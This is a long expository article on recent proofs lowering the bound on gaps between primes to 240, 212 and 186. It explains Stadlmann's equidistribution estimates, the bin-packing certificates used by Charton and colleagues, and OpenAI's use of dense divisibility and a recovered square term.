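The exception comes from the 2025 estimate, where the rough factors must fit into one group of at most 0.32 and another of at most 0.07. If either of the two points has at most two large coordinates, the sum is at most 0.15 + 0.17 = 0.32, and all the factors fit into the larger group. If both points have three or more, at least one large coordinate is no bigger than 0.17/3, or about 0.057. Moving it to the smaller group removes at least 0.028 from the larger one, which leaves at most 0.312.

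The proof of 240 uses moduli only up to x^0.506, well below the level of 0.525, but it still relies on Stadlmann's 2025 estimate because that estimate allows a larger δ. At the top of the range, ω is 0.003. For a group of factors of size x^0.4, the better of her two relaxed versions of Polymath's estimates requires 24ω + 7δ < 0.2, but here the sum is 0.268. Her 2025 estimate requires 48ω + 16δ < 0.6, and here the sum is 0.592. A smaller δ would also satisfy Polymath's condition, but more coordinates would then count as large and the support would shrink.

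The proof then needs a function F on this support whose ratio exceeds 1. General-purpose software is far too slow for the exact integrals in 49 variables, so Stadlmann divides the region into pieces according to how many coordinates lie above δ. On the basic pieces the integral is a polynomial in δ, and she computes its coefficients recursively from integrals in fewer variables. She then uses matrix multiplication to assemble the full result. She finds a good F numerically, rounds its coefficients to rational numbers and evaluates the ratio exactly.

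Stadlmann reports that the ratio exceeds 1 for k = 49. This proves DHL[49,2] and hence H1 ≤ 240. The preprint does not include the value of the ratio or the coefficients of F. She promises to upload the code once she has commented it. The preprint is also inconsistent about the degree of the polynomials, which is at most 21 in the introduction and at most 19 in the section on the computation.

The same bound appeared in a second preprint, which Lewulis (2026), in *Clusters of primes revisited*, describes as concurrent work by Hanxin Zhang. The online encyclopedia MathWorld dates the preprint to 2 September, two days after Stadlmann's.

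### What Stadlmann left unused

The theorems in Stadlmann's preprint are much more general than the bound of 240 requires. There are several ways to push the method further besides using polynomials of higher degree.

One possible improvement is to use several bands. Moduli from the lower bands are smaller and leave more room for rough factors, so the limits on large coordinates can be looser in those bands. Another is to choose the limits by computer. Stadlmann suggests sampling possible sets of rough factors on a fine grid, testing whether each can be divided into suitable groups, and leaving a margin for the points in between. She expects this to give nearly optimal limits, at least when there are few large coordinates. For 240, she instead chose limits that are easy to check by hand. Charton and colleagues later carried out a large numerical search over the parameters.

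The preprint also allows for a prime minorant, though the proof of 240 counts the primes themselves. With Stadlmann's parameters, the minorant would subtract only products of five primes that are all larger than x^(1/5). No number near x is such a product, so the minorant would equal the indicator of the primes. The enlargement behind 246 drops a squared term from the count of primes because that term cannot be negative. Beyond those parameters, a minorant can be negative, and her general version may go as low as −24, so her criterion subtracts a penalty for the dropped term. A minorant is worth using only if the gain from the larger support exceeds the combined loss from the penalty and the lost primes.

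## Axiom Math's proof of 212

Charton and colleagues lowered the bound from 240 to 212 essentially by following Stadlmann's suggestion to choose the limits of the support by computer. They ran numerical experiments on a computing cluster to find better parameters for her support. They did not take up her other suggestions. Their support has a single band, like the one she used for 240. They count the primes themselves, without a minorant, and their polynomials have degree at most 21, the same limit she gives in her introduction.

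The proof has two independent halves. The arithmetic half shows that primes are evenly spread over every modulus the support produces. The variational half gives a function F on the support whose ratio exceeds the threshold.

Most of the new work is in the arithmetic half, where Charton and colleagues list three changes to Stadlmann's argument. They state each equidistribution estimate in terms of the divisors that its proof uses. They check that the moduli have such divisors for every combination of rough factors and every size of modulus, not just for a worst case. They also treat the moduli near x^(1/2) explicitly.

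### The new support

All the parameters are exact fractions. The threshold δ, for example, is 41/2500, and the largest total is 53/200. The table gives them as decimals, next to Stadlmann's.

| | Proof of 240 | Proof of 212 |
|---|---|---|
| k | 49 | 45 |
| Threshold δ for a large coordinate | 0.028 | 0.0164 |
| Largest total of all coordinates | 0.2605 | 0.265 |
| Cutoff for the other k − 1 coordinates when counting primes | 0.2455 | 0.249 |
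| Exponent of the largest moduli | 0.506 | 0.514 |
| Limit on a single large coordinate | 0.15 | 0.1554 |
| Highest limit on the sum of the large coordinates | 0.17 | 0.2162 |
| Most large coordinates a point can have | 6 | 13 |

As in the proof of 240, the exponent of the largest moduli is the largest total plus the lower cutoff, here 0.265 + 0.249 = 0.514. Setting this equal to 1/2 + 2ω gives ω = 7/1000.

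Larger moduli require a smaller δ. Stadlmann's condition is 240ω + 80δ < 3. The left side is 2.96 with her parameters for the bound of 240 and 2.992 with those of Charton and colleagues, so both proofs are almost at the limit. Raising ω from 0.003 to 0.007 requires lowering δ from 0.028 to below 0.0165.

With a smaller δ, more coordinates count as large. In Stadlmann's setting, a random point in 49 dimensions whose coordinates total at most 0.2605 has, on average, only about 0.2 coordinates above 0.028. In the new setting, a random point in 45 dimensions whose coordinates total at most 0.265 has, on average, about 2.5 coordinates above 0.0164. Points with several large coordinates are rare in Stadlmann's setting but common in the new one, so the limits on them matter much more.

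Charton and colleagues use ten limits, where Stadlmann used two. The sum of the large coordinates can be at most 0.1554 if there is one, 0.1588 if there are two, 0.175 if there are three, and so on up to 0.2162 if there are ten or more. No point can have 14 large coordinates, because they would total at least 14 × 0.0164 = 0.2296, which is over the 0.2162 limit.

The paper is a preliminary draft, and some passages still contain older numbers. One calculation uses values that correspond to ω = 0.0065 and δ = 0.0179, which also give 2.992. One proof has limits of 0.155 for one or two large coordinates and 0.17 for three or more. These numbers seem to come from an intermediate stage, when the team had already moved towards larger moduli but still used two limits, as Stadlmann had. They do not affect the result, because the paper's full list of inequalities uses the final values.

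Axiom does not seem to have released a corrected version. In October, Lewulis cited the paper only by title and year. In November, the company's web page on prime gaps, by Chen and colleagues, still covered only the older bound of 246.

### Why the proof needs no minorant

To show that primes are evenly spread, Charton and colleagues use Harman's sieve to break the indicator of the primes into pieces. Each piece is a sum over products of two or more factors of known approximate size. In the most difficult pieces, called Type II, the weights on the factors are nearly arbitrary, and one factor is between x^ξ2 and x^(1−ξ2), where ξ2 is an adjustable parameter.

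A larger ξ2 narrows this range, so the estimates have less to cover. But some products then fit none of the available estimates, and a minorant has to leave them out. In the formulas that Charton and colleagues take from Stadlmann, every such product contains two primes that are each larger than x^(1−2ξ2) but multiply to less than x^ξ2. At ξ2 = 2/5, each prime would be larger than x^(1/5) and the two would multiply to less than x^(2/5), which is impossible. The minorant therefore leaves nothing out and is the indicator of the primes.

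Such pairs can exist for any ξ2 above 2/5, so 2/5 is the largest value that causes no loss. Stadlmann chose the same value for the bound of 240.

Stadlmann's 2025 paper used ξ2 = 0.40481 to reach moduli just past x^0.525. Using that slightly higher value in the proof of 212 would raise the largest permitted δ by only 0.0012 and would introduce the losses that come with a minorant.

### Five estimates and the divisors they need

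The pieces are of three types, and Type II splits further by the size of the shorter factor. The ranges in the table are for the parameters of the 212 proof.

| Estimate | Products it covers | Divisors the modulus must have | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | One factor of size at least x^0.38 with smoothly varying weights | One | Baker and Irving |
| Type IIa | Shorter factor between x^0.457 and x^0.5 | One | Polymath |
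| Type IIb | Shorter factor between x^0.428 and x^0.457 | Two | Polymath |
| Type IIc | Shorter factor between x^0.4 and x^0.428 | Three, one of them a divisor of another | Stadlmann's 2025 paper |
| Type III | Three factors with smoothly varying weights | One | Polymath |

Stadlmann's own estimate covers only a narrow range, but that range determines how large the support can be. The estimate produces the condition on ω and δ and places the strictest requirements on the modulus.

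The first of the three changes, stating the estimates in terms of these divisors, is modest. Charton and colleagues credit the idea to Stadlmann and say they apply it to all five estimates. Her preprint already gives the Type IIc estimate with the same intervals for all three divisors.

Charton and colleagues make some corrections to Stadlmann's preprint. For Type IIb, the rough factors of a modulus have to fit into three groups. The limit on the third group increases with the size of the shorter factor, so only the limit at the smallest size is safe for the whole range. Stadlmann's preprint uses the limit at the largest size, and Charton and colleagues use the right one without comment. The mistake does not affect the bound of 240, because with her parameters all the rough factors fit into the first group and the third stays empty.

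### Packing the rough factors

The second change is more substantial. Determining whether a modulus has the required divisors reduces to a packing problem. Each rough factor must go whole into one of a few bins, and the total exponent in a bin cannot exceed that bin's capacity.

Type IIc has four bins. If the shorter factor has size x^γ and the modulus is about x^(1/2 + 2ω₀), their capacities, apart from safety margins of around 10^(−10), are

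- γ − 2δ − 8ω₀ for the first bin,
- 1/2 − γ − 2ω₀ for the second,
- 4ω₀ + δ for the third,
- 8ω₀ for the fourth.

The packing has to work for every γ from 0.4 to 0.428 and every ω₀ from 0 to 0.007. As the modulus grows, the first two bins shrink and the last two expand. For γ = 0.4, the capacities change as follows.

| Bin | Modulus x^(1/2) | Modulus x^0.514 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3672 | 0.3112 |
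| Second | 0.1 | 0.086 |
| Third | 0.0164 | 0.0444 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0.056 |

The two fixed groups of 0.32 and 0.07 that Stadlmann used to prove the bound of 240 are no longer enough. They hold 0.39 in total, but the rough factors of a modulus can now add up to 2 × 0.2162 = 0.4324.

Two small cases show how the bins determine the limits on the large coordinates. Suppose first that each of the two points has one large coordinate, close to the limit of 0.1554. For γ = 0.4 and a modulus of x^0.514, neither coordinate fits into the second, third or fourth bin, so both must go into the first. Together they take up to 0.3108 of its capacity of 0.3112, so the limit could rise to at most 0.1556.

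Now suppose that each point has two large coordinates of size 0.0794, so that their sum reaches the limit of 0.1588. The modulus is again x^0.514. All four factors together come to 0.3176, and they fit into the first bin if γ is at least 0.4064. If γ is at most 0.4066, one factor fits into the second bin and the other three easily fit into the first. Every γ is therefore covered, but the two ranges overlap only between 0.4064 and 0.4066. With a limit of 0.159, there would be a gap between the ranges, and some moduli would have no valid packing.

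In the second case the critical value of γ is about 0.4065, inside the range from 0.4 to 0.428. Checking only the two ends would miss it, so Charton and colleagues check the whole continuous range.

The proof uses exact certificates. The two points have m and m′ large coordinates, where m and m′ each run from 1 to 13. The order of the points does not matter, so there are 13 × 14 / 2 = 91 pairs (m, m′). Each pair must satisfy five conditions, one for each estimate, which makes 455 cases. A case where one point has no large coordinates follows from the case where it has one, by adding a dummy factor of size δ, packing everything, and then removing the dummy.

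In each case, the possible sizes of the rough factors form a region with flat faces, defined by linear inequalities with rational coefficients. For Type IIc, γ and ω₀ are two further variables. The check works like this:

1. Propose a bin for every rough factor.
2. If some bin is too full on part of the region, cut the region along the flat surface where that bin is exactly full.
3. Repeat on each piece until a single assignment works throughout the piece, or the piece turns out to be empty.

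For every final piece, a list of non-negative rational multipliers proves that the bins are large enough. In the first example above, adding y1 ≤ 0.1554 to y2 ≤ 0.1554 gives y1 + y2 ≤ 0.3108, so the multipliers are 1 and 1. Most cases need a longer combination of inequalities, but anyone can check it by adding fractions. For an empty piece, the multipliers combine the inequalities into a contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −1.

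All 455 cases succeeded, with no piece left undecided. The draft gives only this total, so a reader would have to repeat the search to check the packing from the paper alone. But readers do not have to trust the search, because any successful set of certificates is a proof, however it was found.

### Moduli just below x^(1/2)

The third change closes a thin gap between the classical estimate and the newer ones. The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem covers moduli up to x^(1/2)/(log x)^B for some B, and the packing argument covers moduli from x^(1/2) upwards. The packing argument needs enough small primes to fill up the divisors, which is guaranteed only if the modulus is large enough.

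Charton and colleagues therefore divide the moduli into four ranges.

| Size of the modulus | Method |
|---|---|
| Up to x^(1/2)/(log x)^B | Bombieri–Vinogradov |
| From there to just below x^(1/2) | The packing for x^(1/2), adjusted slightly |
| Exactly x^(1/2) | The packing at ω₀ = 0 |
| Above x^(1/2), up to x^0.514 | The five estimates, with the packing for that size |

The third range contains at most one integer and usually none. It has its own row because its bins are the starting point for the second range.

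The difficulty in the second range is the fourth bin of Type IIc. Its capacity, 8ω₀, is zero for moduli of size x^(1/2) and negative for smaller ones. Leaving the bin empty does not help, because the construction of the third divisor relies on the capacity being nonnegative. Stadlmann also states the condition for slightly negative values of ω₀, but it cannot hold as written for those values.

The packing that works at x^(1/2) still works slightly below it because the bins have safety margins. The capacity of the fourth bin at x^(1/2), which rounds to zero, is 5.5 × 10^(−11). For a modulus of x^(1/2 − κ), it falls by 4κ, so it stays non-negative as long as κ is at most about 1.4 × 10^(−11). The other bins change by similarly tiny amounts and have their own margins.

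This is enough because (log x)^B is a smaller and smaller power of x as x grows, so the whole second range eventually lies within the permitted distance of x^(1/2). Even with B = 1, x needs almost a trillion digits before this happens, but that doesn't matter because the proof only has to produce pairs of primes for all sufficiently large x. The same repair should work for 240, where the first two bins have more room to spare.

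### The function and its ratio

For the variational half of the proof, Charton and colleagues multiply all coordinates by four, which changes the threshold for the ratio from 1 to the more familiar 4. The 45 coordinates can now sum to at most L = 1.06.

They look for F among symmetric polynomials. Let Pj be the sum of the jth powers of the coordinates, so P1 is their total. They build F from products of a power of L − P1 with power sums of even degree, such as (L − P1)³ · P2 · P4, which has degree 9. The total degree is at most 21.

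These building blocks are easy to count. The even power sums in a product have a combined degree of 2n for some n from 0 to 10. There are as many ways to choose them as there are ways to write n as a sum of positive integers, ignoring order. The power of L − P1 can then be anything from 0 to 21 − 2n, which gives 22 − 2n choices. Adding up the possibilities for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives

22 + 20 + 36 + 48 + 70 + 84 + 110 + 120 + 132 + 120 + 84 = 846.

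A candidate for F is therefore a list of 846 coefficients.

The integrals have to be exact, since the final margin is small. Charton and colleagues divide the support according to which coordinates are large. They subtract the threshold from each large coordinate so that all coordinates start at zero, and remove the remaining upper limits by inclusion–exclusion. This leaves integrals of monomials over simplices, for which there is a simple formula. Over the region where m non-negative variables add up to at most R, the integral of z1^e1 · … · zm^em is

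R^(m + e) · e1! · … · em! / (m + e)!, where e = e1 + … + em.

For instance, the integral of z1 over the triangle z1 + z2 ≤ 1 is 1/3! = 1/6. With rational coefficients and limits, every result is a fraction, so there is no rounding error.

The integrals J in the numerator require one more step, because they first integrate F over a single coordinate with the other 44 fixed. The maximum value of that coordinate depends on the others. In the original units, suppose that the other 44 add up to 0.16 and include one large coordinate of 0.15. The limit on the total would allow the last coordinate to reach 0.105. But two large coordinates can add up to at most 0.1588, so if the last coordinate were also large, it could be at most 0.0088. That is below the threshold for being large, so the last coordinate must be small, at most 0.0164. The proof divides the region again according to which limit applies,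 and the result on each part is again a polynomial.

Charton and colleagues chose an F for which the ratio is 4.00438…, which is above 4. They give the ratio to 20 decimal places but do not print the 846 coefficients. The inequality is an assumption in the Lean file written by the company's AI system, AxiomProver. Charton and colleagues checked it separately in exact arithmetic.

Polymath's upper limit for the ordinary simplex, k/(k − 1) · log k, is 3.893 at k = 45, so no function on that simplex can reach 4. The new, larger support raises the ratio by at least 0.11. The ratio exceeds 4 by only about 0.004, and the limit for the simplex falls by about 0.02 each time k goes down by one. Reaching k = 44 would therefore probably take an even larger support, not just a better polynomial.

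### The 45-element set

Together, the two halves prove DHL[45,2]. To turn this into a bound, Charton and colleagues use the following set of 45 even numbers, sorted here by last digit.

| Last digit | Elements |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 30, 50, 60, 80, 110, 140, 150, 170, 180, 200, 210 |
| 2 | 2, 12, 72, 92, 102, 122, 162, 182, 192, 212 |
| 4 | 14, 24, 44, 54, 74, 84, 114, 134, 144, 164, 194, 204 |
| 6 | 26, 36, 56, 66, 96, 116, 126, 156, 176, 186, 206 |

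To confirm that the set is admissible, one has to find, for each of the 14 primes up to 43, a remainder that no element leaves. For 2, the missing remainder is 1, since every element is even. For 5 it is 3, since a number that leaves remainder 3 on division by 5 ends in 3 or 8, and no element does. For 43 it is also 3, since the only candidates up to 212 are 3, 46, 89, 132 and 175, and none is in the set. The other primes can be checked the same way.

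The diameter of the set is 212, so H1 ≤ 212.

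## OpenAI's proof of 186

OpenAI's proof establishes DHL[40,2], where Charton and colleagues had reached k = 45. Its moduli go up to x^0.5253, compared with x^0.514 in the proof of 212, but it uses levels of distribution that Polymath and Stadlmann had already published. Most of the gain comes from allowing the function F a larger support. The proofs of 240 and 212 limit the sizes of the large divisors, whereas this proof limits the primes that divide them. A smaller gain comes from recovering part of a term that Polymath's proof of 246 discards.

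### The divisor sums and their moduli

Let A(n) be the divisor sum whose square is the sieve weight, so that w(n) = A(n)². The hard part is to estimate the sum of A² over those n for which a given entry n + hi is prime. The ith divisor is then 1, and A becomes a sum over divisors of the other 39 entries. Let B be an approximation to this sum that keeps only terms in which the 39 divisors have a fairly small product. For every n,

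A² = 2AB − B² + (A − B)².

As in Polymath's proof of 246, dropping the last square leaves a lower bound and avoids the largest moduli, which come from A². If A = 5 and B = 3, for example, the bound is 30 − 9 = 21, while the true value is 25.

The product of the divisors is at most x^0.2743 in A and x^0.2499 in B. The proof later also uses a slightly larger approximation, B′, with a cutoff of x^0.251. Each term in a product of two sums combines one list of divisors from each sum, so the exponents add.

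| Product | Largest modulus | Where it occurs | What covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A² | x^0.5486 | Total of the weights, without primes | Counting integers in remainder classes |
| AB | x^0.5242 | Count of primes | Estimates for densely divisible moduli, up to level 0.525 |
| B² | x^0.4998 | Count of primes | Bombieri–Vinogradov |
| AB′ | x^0.5253 | Correction to the count | Stadlmann's prime minorant |
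| B′² | x^0.5020 | Correction to the count | An estimate for doubly densely divisible moduli, level 0.5062 |

Counting integers still works for moduli of size x^0.5486, but none of the proof's estimates for primes covers moduli that large. The unrounded exponent in the fourth row is 0.5252997, just below the minorant's level of 0.5253.

A level of 0.525 lowers the threshold for the variational ratio from 4 to 2/0.525, or about 3.81. At k = 40, Polymath's upper limit for the ratio on the ordinary simplex is 3.783, so no function on the simplex could reach the threshold, even if the primes were known to be evenly spread over every modulus up to x^0.525. The proof therefore needs both the higher level and a support that extends beyond the simplex.

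### Dense divisibility

The estimates that cover AB apply only to densely divisible moduli. A number is Y-densely divisible if each of its divisors greater than 1 is at most Y times the next smaller divisor.

In the double version, the divisors that are themselves densely divisible must form a list without such gaps, from 1 up to the number itself. A number m satisfies the triple version if, for every target U from 1 to Ym, its factorisations m = uv with v between U/Y and U include one in which u is doubly densely divisible, one in which v is, and one in which both are singly densely divisible.

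Sarajian and Weingartner (2025), in *An extension of smooth numbers*, list the first examples for Y = 2.

| Order | Members up to 32 |
|---|---|
| Single | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 18, 20, 24, 28, 30, 32 |
| Double | 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 24, 32 |
| Triple | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24, 32 |
| Quadruple and higher | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 |

The number 6 is in the first row because each of its divisors 1, 2, 3, 6 is at most twice the one before. It is not in the second row because 3 is not 2-densely divisible, and without 3 the step from 2 to 6 is too large. The last row contains only powers of 2, which are the numbers with no prime factor above 2. In general, the numbers that are Y-densely divisible to every order are exactly those with no prime factor above Y, called Y-smooth numbers.

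Dense divisibility is much more common than smoothness. Sarajian and Weingartner show that the share of numbers up to x that are triply Y-densely divisible falls roughly like (log Y / log x)^4.2. The exponent grows without limit as the order of dense divisibility rises, so the share of smooth numbers must fall faster than any fixed power.

Proofs of equidistribution use the property to factor the modulus. Stadlmann notes that one of Polymath's arguments uses it to obtain factors q and r, with r in a prescribed range. Her 2025 estimate needs further divisors of both q and r. Triple dense divisibility supplies them, because it allows q and r to be chosen so that both are singly densely divisible. Stadlmann had only indicated this extension, and OpenAI works out the details in an appendix.

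### Splitting the cube of each prime

Each modulus in AB is essentially the least common multiple Q of two numbers. One is D, the product of a list of divisors from A, and the other is E, the product of a list from B. (The modulus also includes the product W of the very small primes, which does no harm to dense divisibility.) Q has to be densely divisible, but the proof can only restrict D and E separately, because it fixes the supports before forming any pairs.

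Requiring D and E to be densely divisible themselves would not work. The coefficient attached to a list of divisors depends on the values of F at multiples of that list, so if D is in the support, all its divisors must be too. But a divisor of a densely divisible number need not be densely divisible. For Y = 2, the number 12 is densely divisible but its divisor 3 is not.

The solution starts from a test on prime factors that Sarajian and Weingartner prove. For a prime p, let Q(<p) be the product of the prime factors of Q that are smaller than p, and let Q(≥p) be the product of the others. A squarefree number Q is triply Y-densely divisible if

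p³ ≤ Y · Q(<p) for every prime factor p of Q above Y.

So a large prime is allowed as long as there are enough smaller primes to go with it. The test is sufficient but not necessary. With Y = 2, the number 24 = 8 · 3 fails the analogous test for numbers with repeated factors, since 27 is more than 2 · 8, but 24 is still in the third row of the table.

Proposition 2.3 of OpenAI's paper turns this test into separate conditions on D and E. Choose two functions f and g with f(t) · g(t) = t³, both at least 1 and never decreasing. Choose a size X and two limits K and L with KL ≤ XY. The conditions on the squarefree numbers D and E are:

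- for every prime factor p of D above Y, f(p) · D(≥p) ≤ K and g(p) ≤ L;
- for every prime factor p of E above Y, g(p) · E(≥p) ≤ L and f(p) ≤ K.

If Q is larger than X, these conditions make it triply Y-densely divisible.

The proof is short. Take a prime factor p of Q above Y, and suppose that it divides D. The first condition says that f(p) · D(≥p) ≤ K. The corresponding bound for E, g(p) · E(≥p) ≤ L, also holds. If E has prime factors of size p or more, let q be the smallest of them. Then E(≥p) = E(≥q) and g(p) ≤ g(q), so the bound follows from the condition on E at q. If E has no such factor, E(≥p) = 1 and the bound is just g(p) ≤ L. Multiplying the two bounds gives

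p³ · D(≥p) · E(≥p) ≤ KL ≤ XY.

Since Q(≥p) divides D(≥p) · E(≥p), it follows that p³ ≤ XY/Q(≥p). Replacing X by the larger number Q gives p³ ≤ Y · Q(<p), which is the test. If p divides E instead, the same argument works with the roles exchanged.

Here is a small example with Y = 10, f(t) = t and g(t) = t². Let

D = 2 · 3 · 5 · 17 = 510 and E = 5 · 7 · 11 = 385.

Neither D nor E is 10-smooth, and neither passes the test by itself. D fails because 17³ = 4,913 is more than 10 · 30 = 300, and E fails because 11³ = 1,331 is more than 10 · 35 = 350.

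Take K = 289, L = 1,331 and X = 38,466, so that KL = 384,659 is just below XY = 384,660. The only prime factor of D above 10 is 17, for which f(17) · D(≥17) = 17 · 17 = 289 and g(17) = 289. The only one of E is 11, for which g(11) · E(≥11) = 121 · 11 = 1,331 and f(11) = 11. All four conditions hold. The least common multiple is

Q = 2 · 3 · 5 · 7 · 11 · 17 = 39,270,

which is larger than X, so Q must be triply 10-densely divisible. The test confirms it directly: 11³ = 1,331 is at most 10 · 210 = 2,100, and 17³ = 4,913 is at most 10 · 2,310 = 23,100. The 7 and 11 from E make up for the small primes that D lacks. The shared factor of 5 causes no trouble, although it counts only once in Q.

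Every divisor of an allowed D is also allowed, because removing a prime from D cannot increase D(≥p).

The proposition leaves f and g open, and OpenAI chooses them in the numerical optimisation. For smaller primes it splits the cube evenly, giving p^1.5 to each side. Once f reaches a certain value, it stays constant and g takes the rest. If K and L are equal, for example, an even split throughout would limit the largest primes of both D and E to K^0.4. The split in the proof instead raises the limit for D to K^0.425 and lowers the limit for E only to K^0.394.

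### A larger support at the same level

At the top of the range, the levels of distribution allow only very small values of Y = x^δ. For moduli near x^0.5242, Stadlmann's condition 240ω + 80δ < 3 requires δ to be below about 0.0012. If the moduli had to be smooth, all their prime factors would have to be smaller than x^0.0012.

Dense divisibility is far less restrictive. Suppose a modulus Q has one large prime factor p and otherwise only very small ones. Then Q(<p) = Q/p, and the test becomes p⁴ ≤ YQ. When Q is about x^0.5242, this allows p up to about x^0.131. For double and single dense divisibility, the test becomes p³ ≤ YQ and p² ≤ YQ respectively, so p can be as large as the cube root or the square root of YQ. The table gives the exponent of x for the largest permitted prime, with a dash where the estimate does not apply.

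| Modulus | Smooth, by Stadlmann's condition | Triple | Double | Single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x^0.502 | 0.0345 | 0.134 | 0.179 | 0.266 |
| x^0.51 | 0.0225 | 0.133 | 0.177 | 0.263 |
| x^0.52 | 0.0075 | 0.132 | 0.174 | – |
| x^0.5242 | 0.0012 | 0.131 | – | – |

In the smooth column the limit falls sharply as the moduli grow, but in the other columns it hardly changes. This lets the support grow without a better exponent. The old estimates already covered these moduli, and the new conditions let the sieve use more of them.

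The proof divides the moduli above x^(1/2) into ranges and chooses an order of dense divisibility and a value of Y for each. The support must satisfy the conditions for all the ranges. OpenAI proves a simpler counterpart of Proposition 2.3 for the single and double versions. The single version needs a prime-factor condition only on D.

Many lists of divisors are exempt from these conditions. If D is at most x^0.249, then even a product of x^0.251 from B′ keeps the modulus at or below x^(1/2), where Bombieri–Vinogradov applies. For such D, the only restriction is that every prime is at most x^0.19037. In 40 dimensions, however, about 98 per cent of the volume of the simplex up to x^0.2743 lies above x^0.249. F is not spread evenly over this volume, but the larger cutoff is still useful only if the conditions are mild above x^0.249.

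They are fairly mild because D is a product of 40 divisors. When Y is small, the test applies to nearly all the primes in Q, and each needs enough primes below it. A typical integer often has too few. In a typical large integer m, prime factors below m^0.01 account for 1 per cent of log m on average. In a product D of 40 typical integers whose sizes are uniformly distributed over the simplex, prime factors below D^0.01 account for about 33 per cent of log D.

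To benefit from this, F has to depend on more than the sizes of the divisors. The number 30,030 = 2 · 3 · 5 · 7 · 11 · 13 and the prime 30,029 have almost the same size, so a function of size alone gives them nearly the same value. The proofs of 240 and 212 therefore treat every large divisor as if it were prime. In OpenAI's version, the inputs to F for each divisor are the total size of its small prime factors and the individual sizes of its larger ones. The integrals then average over the ways a divisor of a given size can factor. The support of F can include a large divisor made of small primes and exclude a prime of the same size.

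### Recovering part of the dropped square

The second gain comes from the term (A − B)². For any number C,

(A − B)² ≥ 2(A − B)C − C²,

because the difference between the two sides is (A − B − C)². With A = 5, B = 3 and C = 1, the right-hand side recovers 3 of the 4 that the first step dropped. A better approximation to A − B recovers more.

The proof essentially takes C = B′ − B, which consists mainly of the terms whose divisors have a product between x^0.2499 and x^0.251. Even this small increase in the cutoff enlarges the volume of the 39-dimensional simplex by about 18 per cent.

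The obstacle is the product AC, whose moduli go up to x^0.5253. The estimates for primes only cover moduli up to x^0.525, but the estimates for Stadlmann's minorant ρ cover all the moduli of AC. This minorant equals χ − b, where χ is 1 on primes and 0 elsewhere, and b is never negative. The function b is non-zero only on the products of five primes where ρ is negative, and its total is at most 1/50,000 of the total of χ.

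OpenAI uses ρ to evaluate the cross term 2(A − B)C and keeps χ in the main count. Replacing χ by ρ there leaves an error of 2b(A − B)C, which can be positive or negative. For any η > 0, this error is at least −ηb(A − B)² − bC²/η. Putting everything together gives the hybrid inequality

χA² ≥ χ(2AB − B²) + 2ρ(A − B)C − χC² − ηb(A − B)² − bC²/η.

It holds for every n, since the left side minus the right side is

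χ(A − B − C)² + (b/η)(η(A − B) + C)².

Known estimates cover most of the terms on the right. The moduli in C² stay below x^0.502, and in that range both χ and ρ have an equidistribution estimate for doubly densely divisible moduli. Subtracting one estimate from the other evaluates the sum of bC².

That leaves b(A − B)². The small total of b does not settle the matter, because (A − B)² might be unusually large exactly where b is non-zero. Nor can the proof subtract two estimates here, since the moduli of A² are too large for either. It needs only an upper bound, however, and it gets one by counting integers:

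1. The cap of x^0.19037 on the primes in the divisors lies just below the smallest prime in the products where b is non-zero. If n + hi is such a product, its divisor must therefore be 1, just as when n + hi is prime.
2. Apart from a negligible set of numbers with repeated factors, b is at most 2.4 times the number of pairs of primes p < q that divide n + hi, are each at least x^0.19038 and have a product below x^0.40481. Five primes form ten pairs. In the worst case all ten qualify and b is at most 24.
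3. For each pair, a classical upper-bound sieve counts the n for which the remaining factor (n + hi)/pq has no small prime factors.

The exponents leave just enough room for the third step. The pair uses up to 0.405 and the square (A − B)² uses up to 0.55, which leaves at least 0.045 for the extra sieve before the moduli reach x.

The result is that the sum of b(A − B)² is at most 0.34 times the main term that the same square would have if one summed it over primes. If b and (A − B)² were unrelated, the factor would be at most 1/50,000, so this bound is some 17,000 times weaker. It does little damage because η is adjustable. Let J⁺ be the part of the integral that C can recover, and let E⁰ be the integral for everything that dropping the square lost. With the best η, the amount recovered is at least

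(0.99998 · √J⁺ − √(0.34 · E⁰/50,000))²,

provided that the expression in brackets is positive. The second square root is only about 0.0026 · √E⁰. For the numerical work, OpenAI replaces this formula by a simpler lower bound, roughly 0.992 · J⁺ − 0.00084 · E⁰.

The proof uses the published minorant unchanged but repairs some steps in the argument for the minorant's level of distribution. For example, an ordering condition on the primes was too strict in one of the regions Stadlmann used.

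### The integrals

The idea of using dense divisibility to enlarge the support dates from 2014. Polymath pointed out that their strongest equidistribution results already covered densely divisible moduli, and that one could use this to replace the truncated simplex with a more complicated region. They did not pursue it for H1 because they could not evaluate the integrals quickly and accurately enough for k near 50. A single polynomial is also a poor choice of F on such a region. Polymath expected the best F to be piecewise polynomial, with high degree on some pieces, low degree on others and the value zero on the rest, but they had no systematic way to choose the degree on each piece.

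OpenAI first integrates over a simpler region that contains the true support, rather than over the support itself. The only restrictions on this region are a cutoff on the total size and a cap on the largest prime, which becomes stricter as the total grows. F is a step function on a mesh that divides the range of sizes into 98,304 equal parts. A computer calculation gives rigorous upper and lower bounds for the integrals over this region.

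The second stage cuts F back to the true support and bounds the resulting loss. Some points satisfy the cap on the largest prime but violate the conditions of Proposition 2.3 at a smaller prime. In the example with K = 289, D could contain 17 but not both 13 and 17, because f(13) · D(≥13) would then be 13 · 13 · 17 = 2,873, which exceeds K. Typical failures therefore involve several fairly large primes.

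OpenAI sorts the failures into six classes, two for the support of A and four for the supports of B and B′. Within each class, it separately bounds failures at low primes, failures with exactly two primes above a chosen size, and failures with three or more such primes. Classes can overlap, but this can only overcount the total loss, so the final bound remains valid. The method gives a slightly lower ratio, but a computer can handle its integrals.

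### The numerical margin

The proof measures sizes against R = x^0.2624989. In these units, DHL[40,2] follows if

0.2624989 · (J − losses) > I.

Here I is the integral of F² over the simpler region. J is the sum over all 40 entries of the main integral plus the recovered amount, and the losses come from cutting F back to the true support. The computation shows that

- 0.2624989 · J/I is more than 1.000206,
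- the losses are less than 0.000697 · I.

The losses have the same factor in front as J, so they lower the ratio by less than 0.2624989 · 0.000697, or about 0.000183. What remains above 1 is at least

0.000206 − 0.000183 = 0.000023,

which is more than 1/50,000.

The support losses thus use up almost nine tenths of the excess. Polymath's ratio for 246 and that of Charton and colleagues for 212 both exceed their threshold of 4 by about 0.1 per cent, a relative margin nearly 50 times as large as the one left here. A proof with rigorous bounds is valid however small its margin, but an error of one part in 10,000 in J, or an overlooked class of failures of that size, would be enough to invalidate the argument for k = 40.

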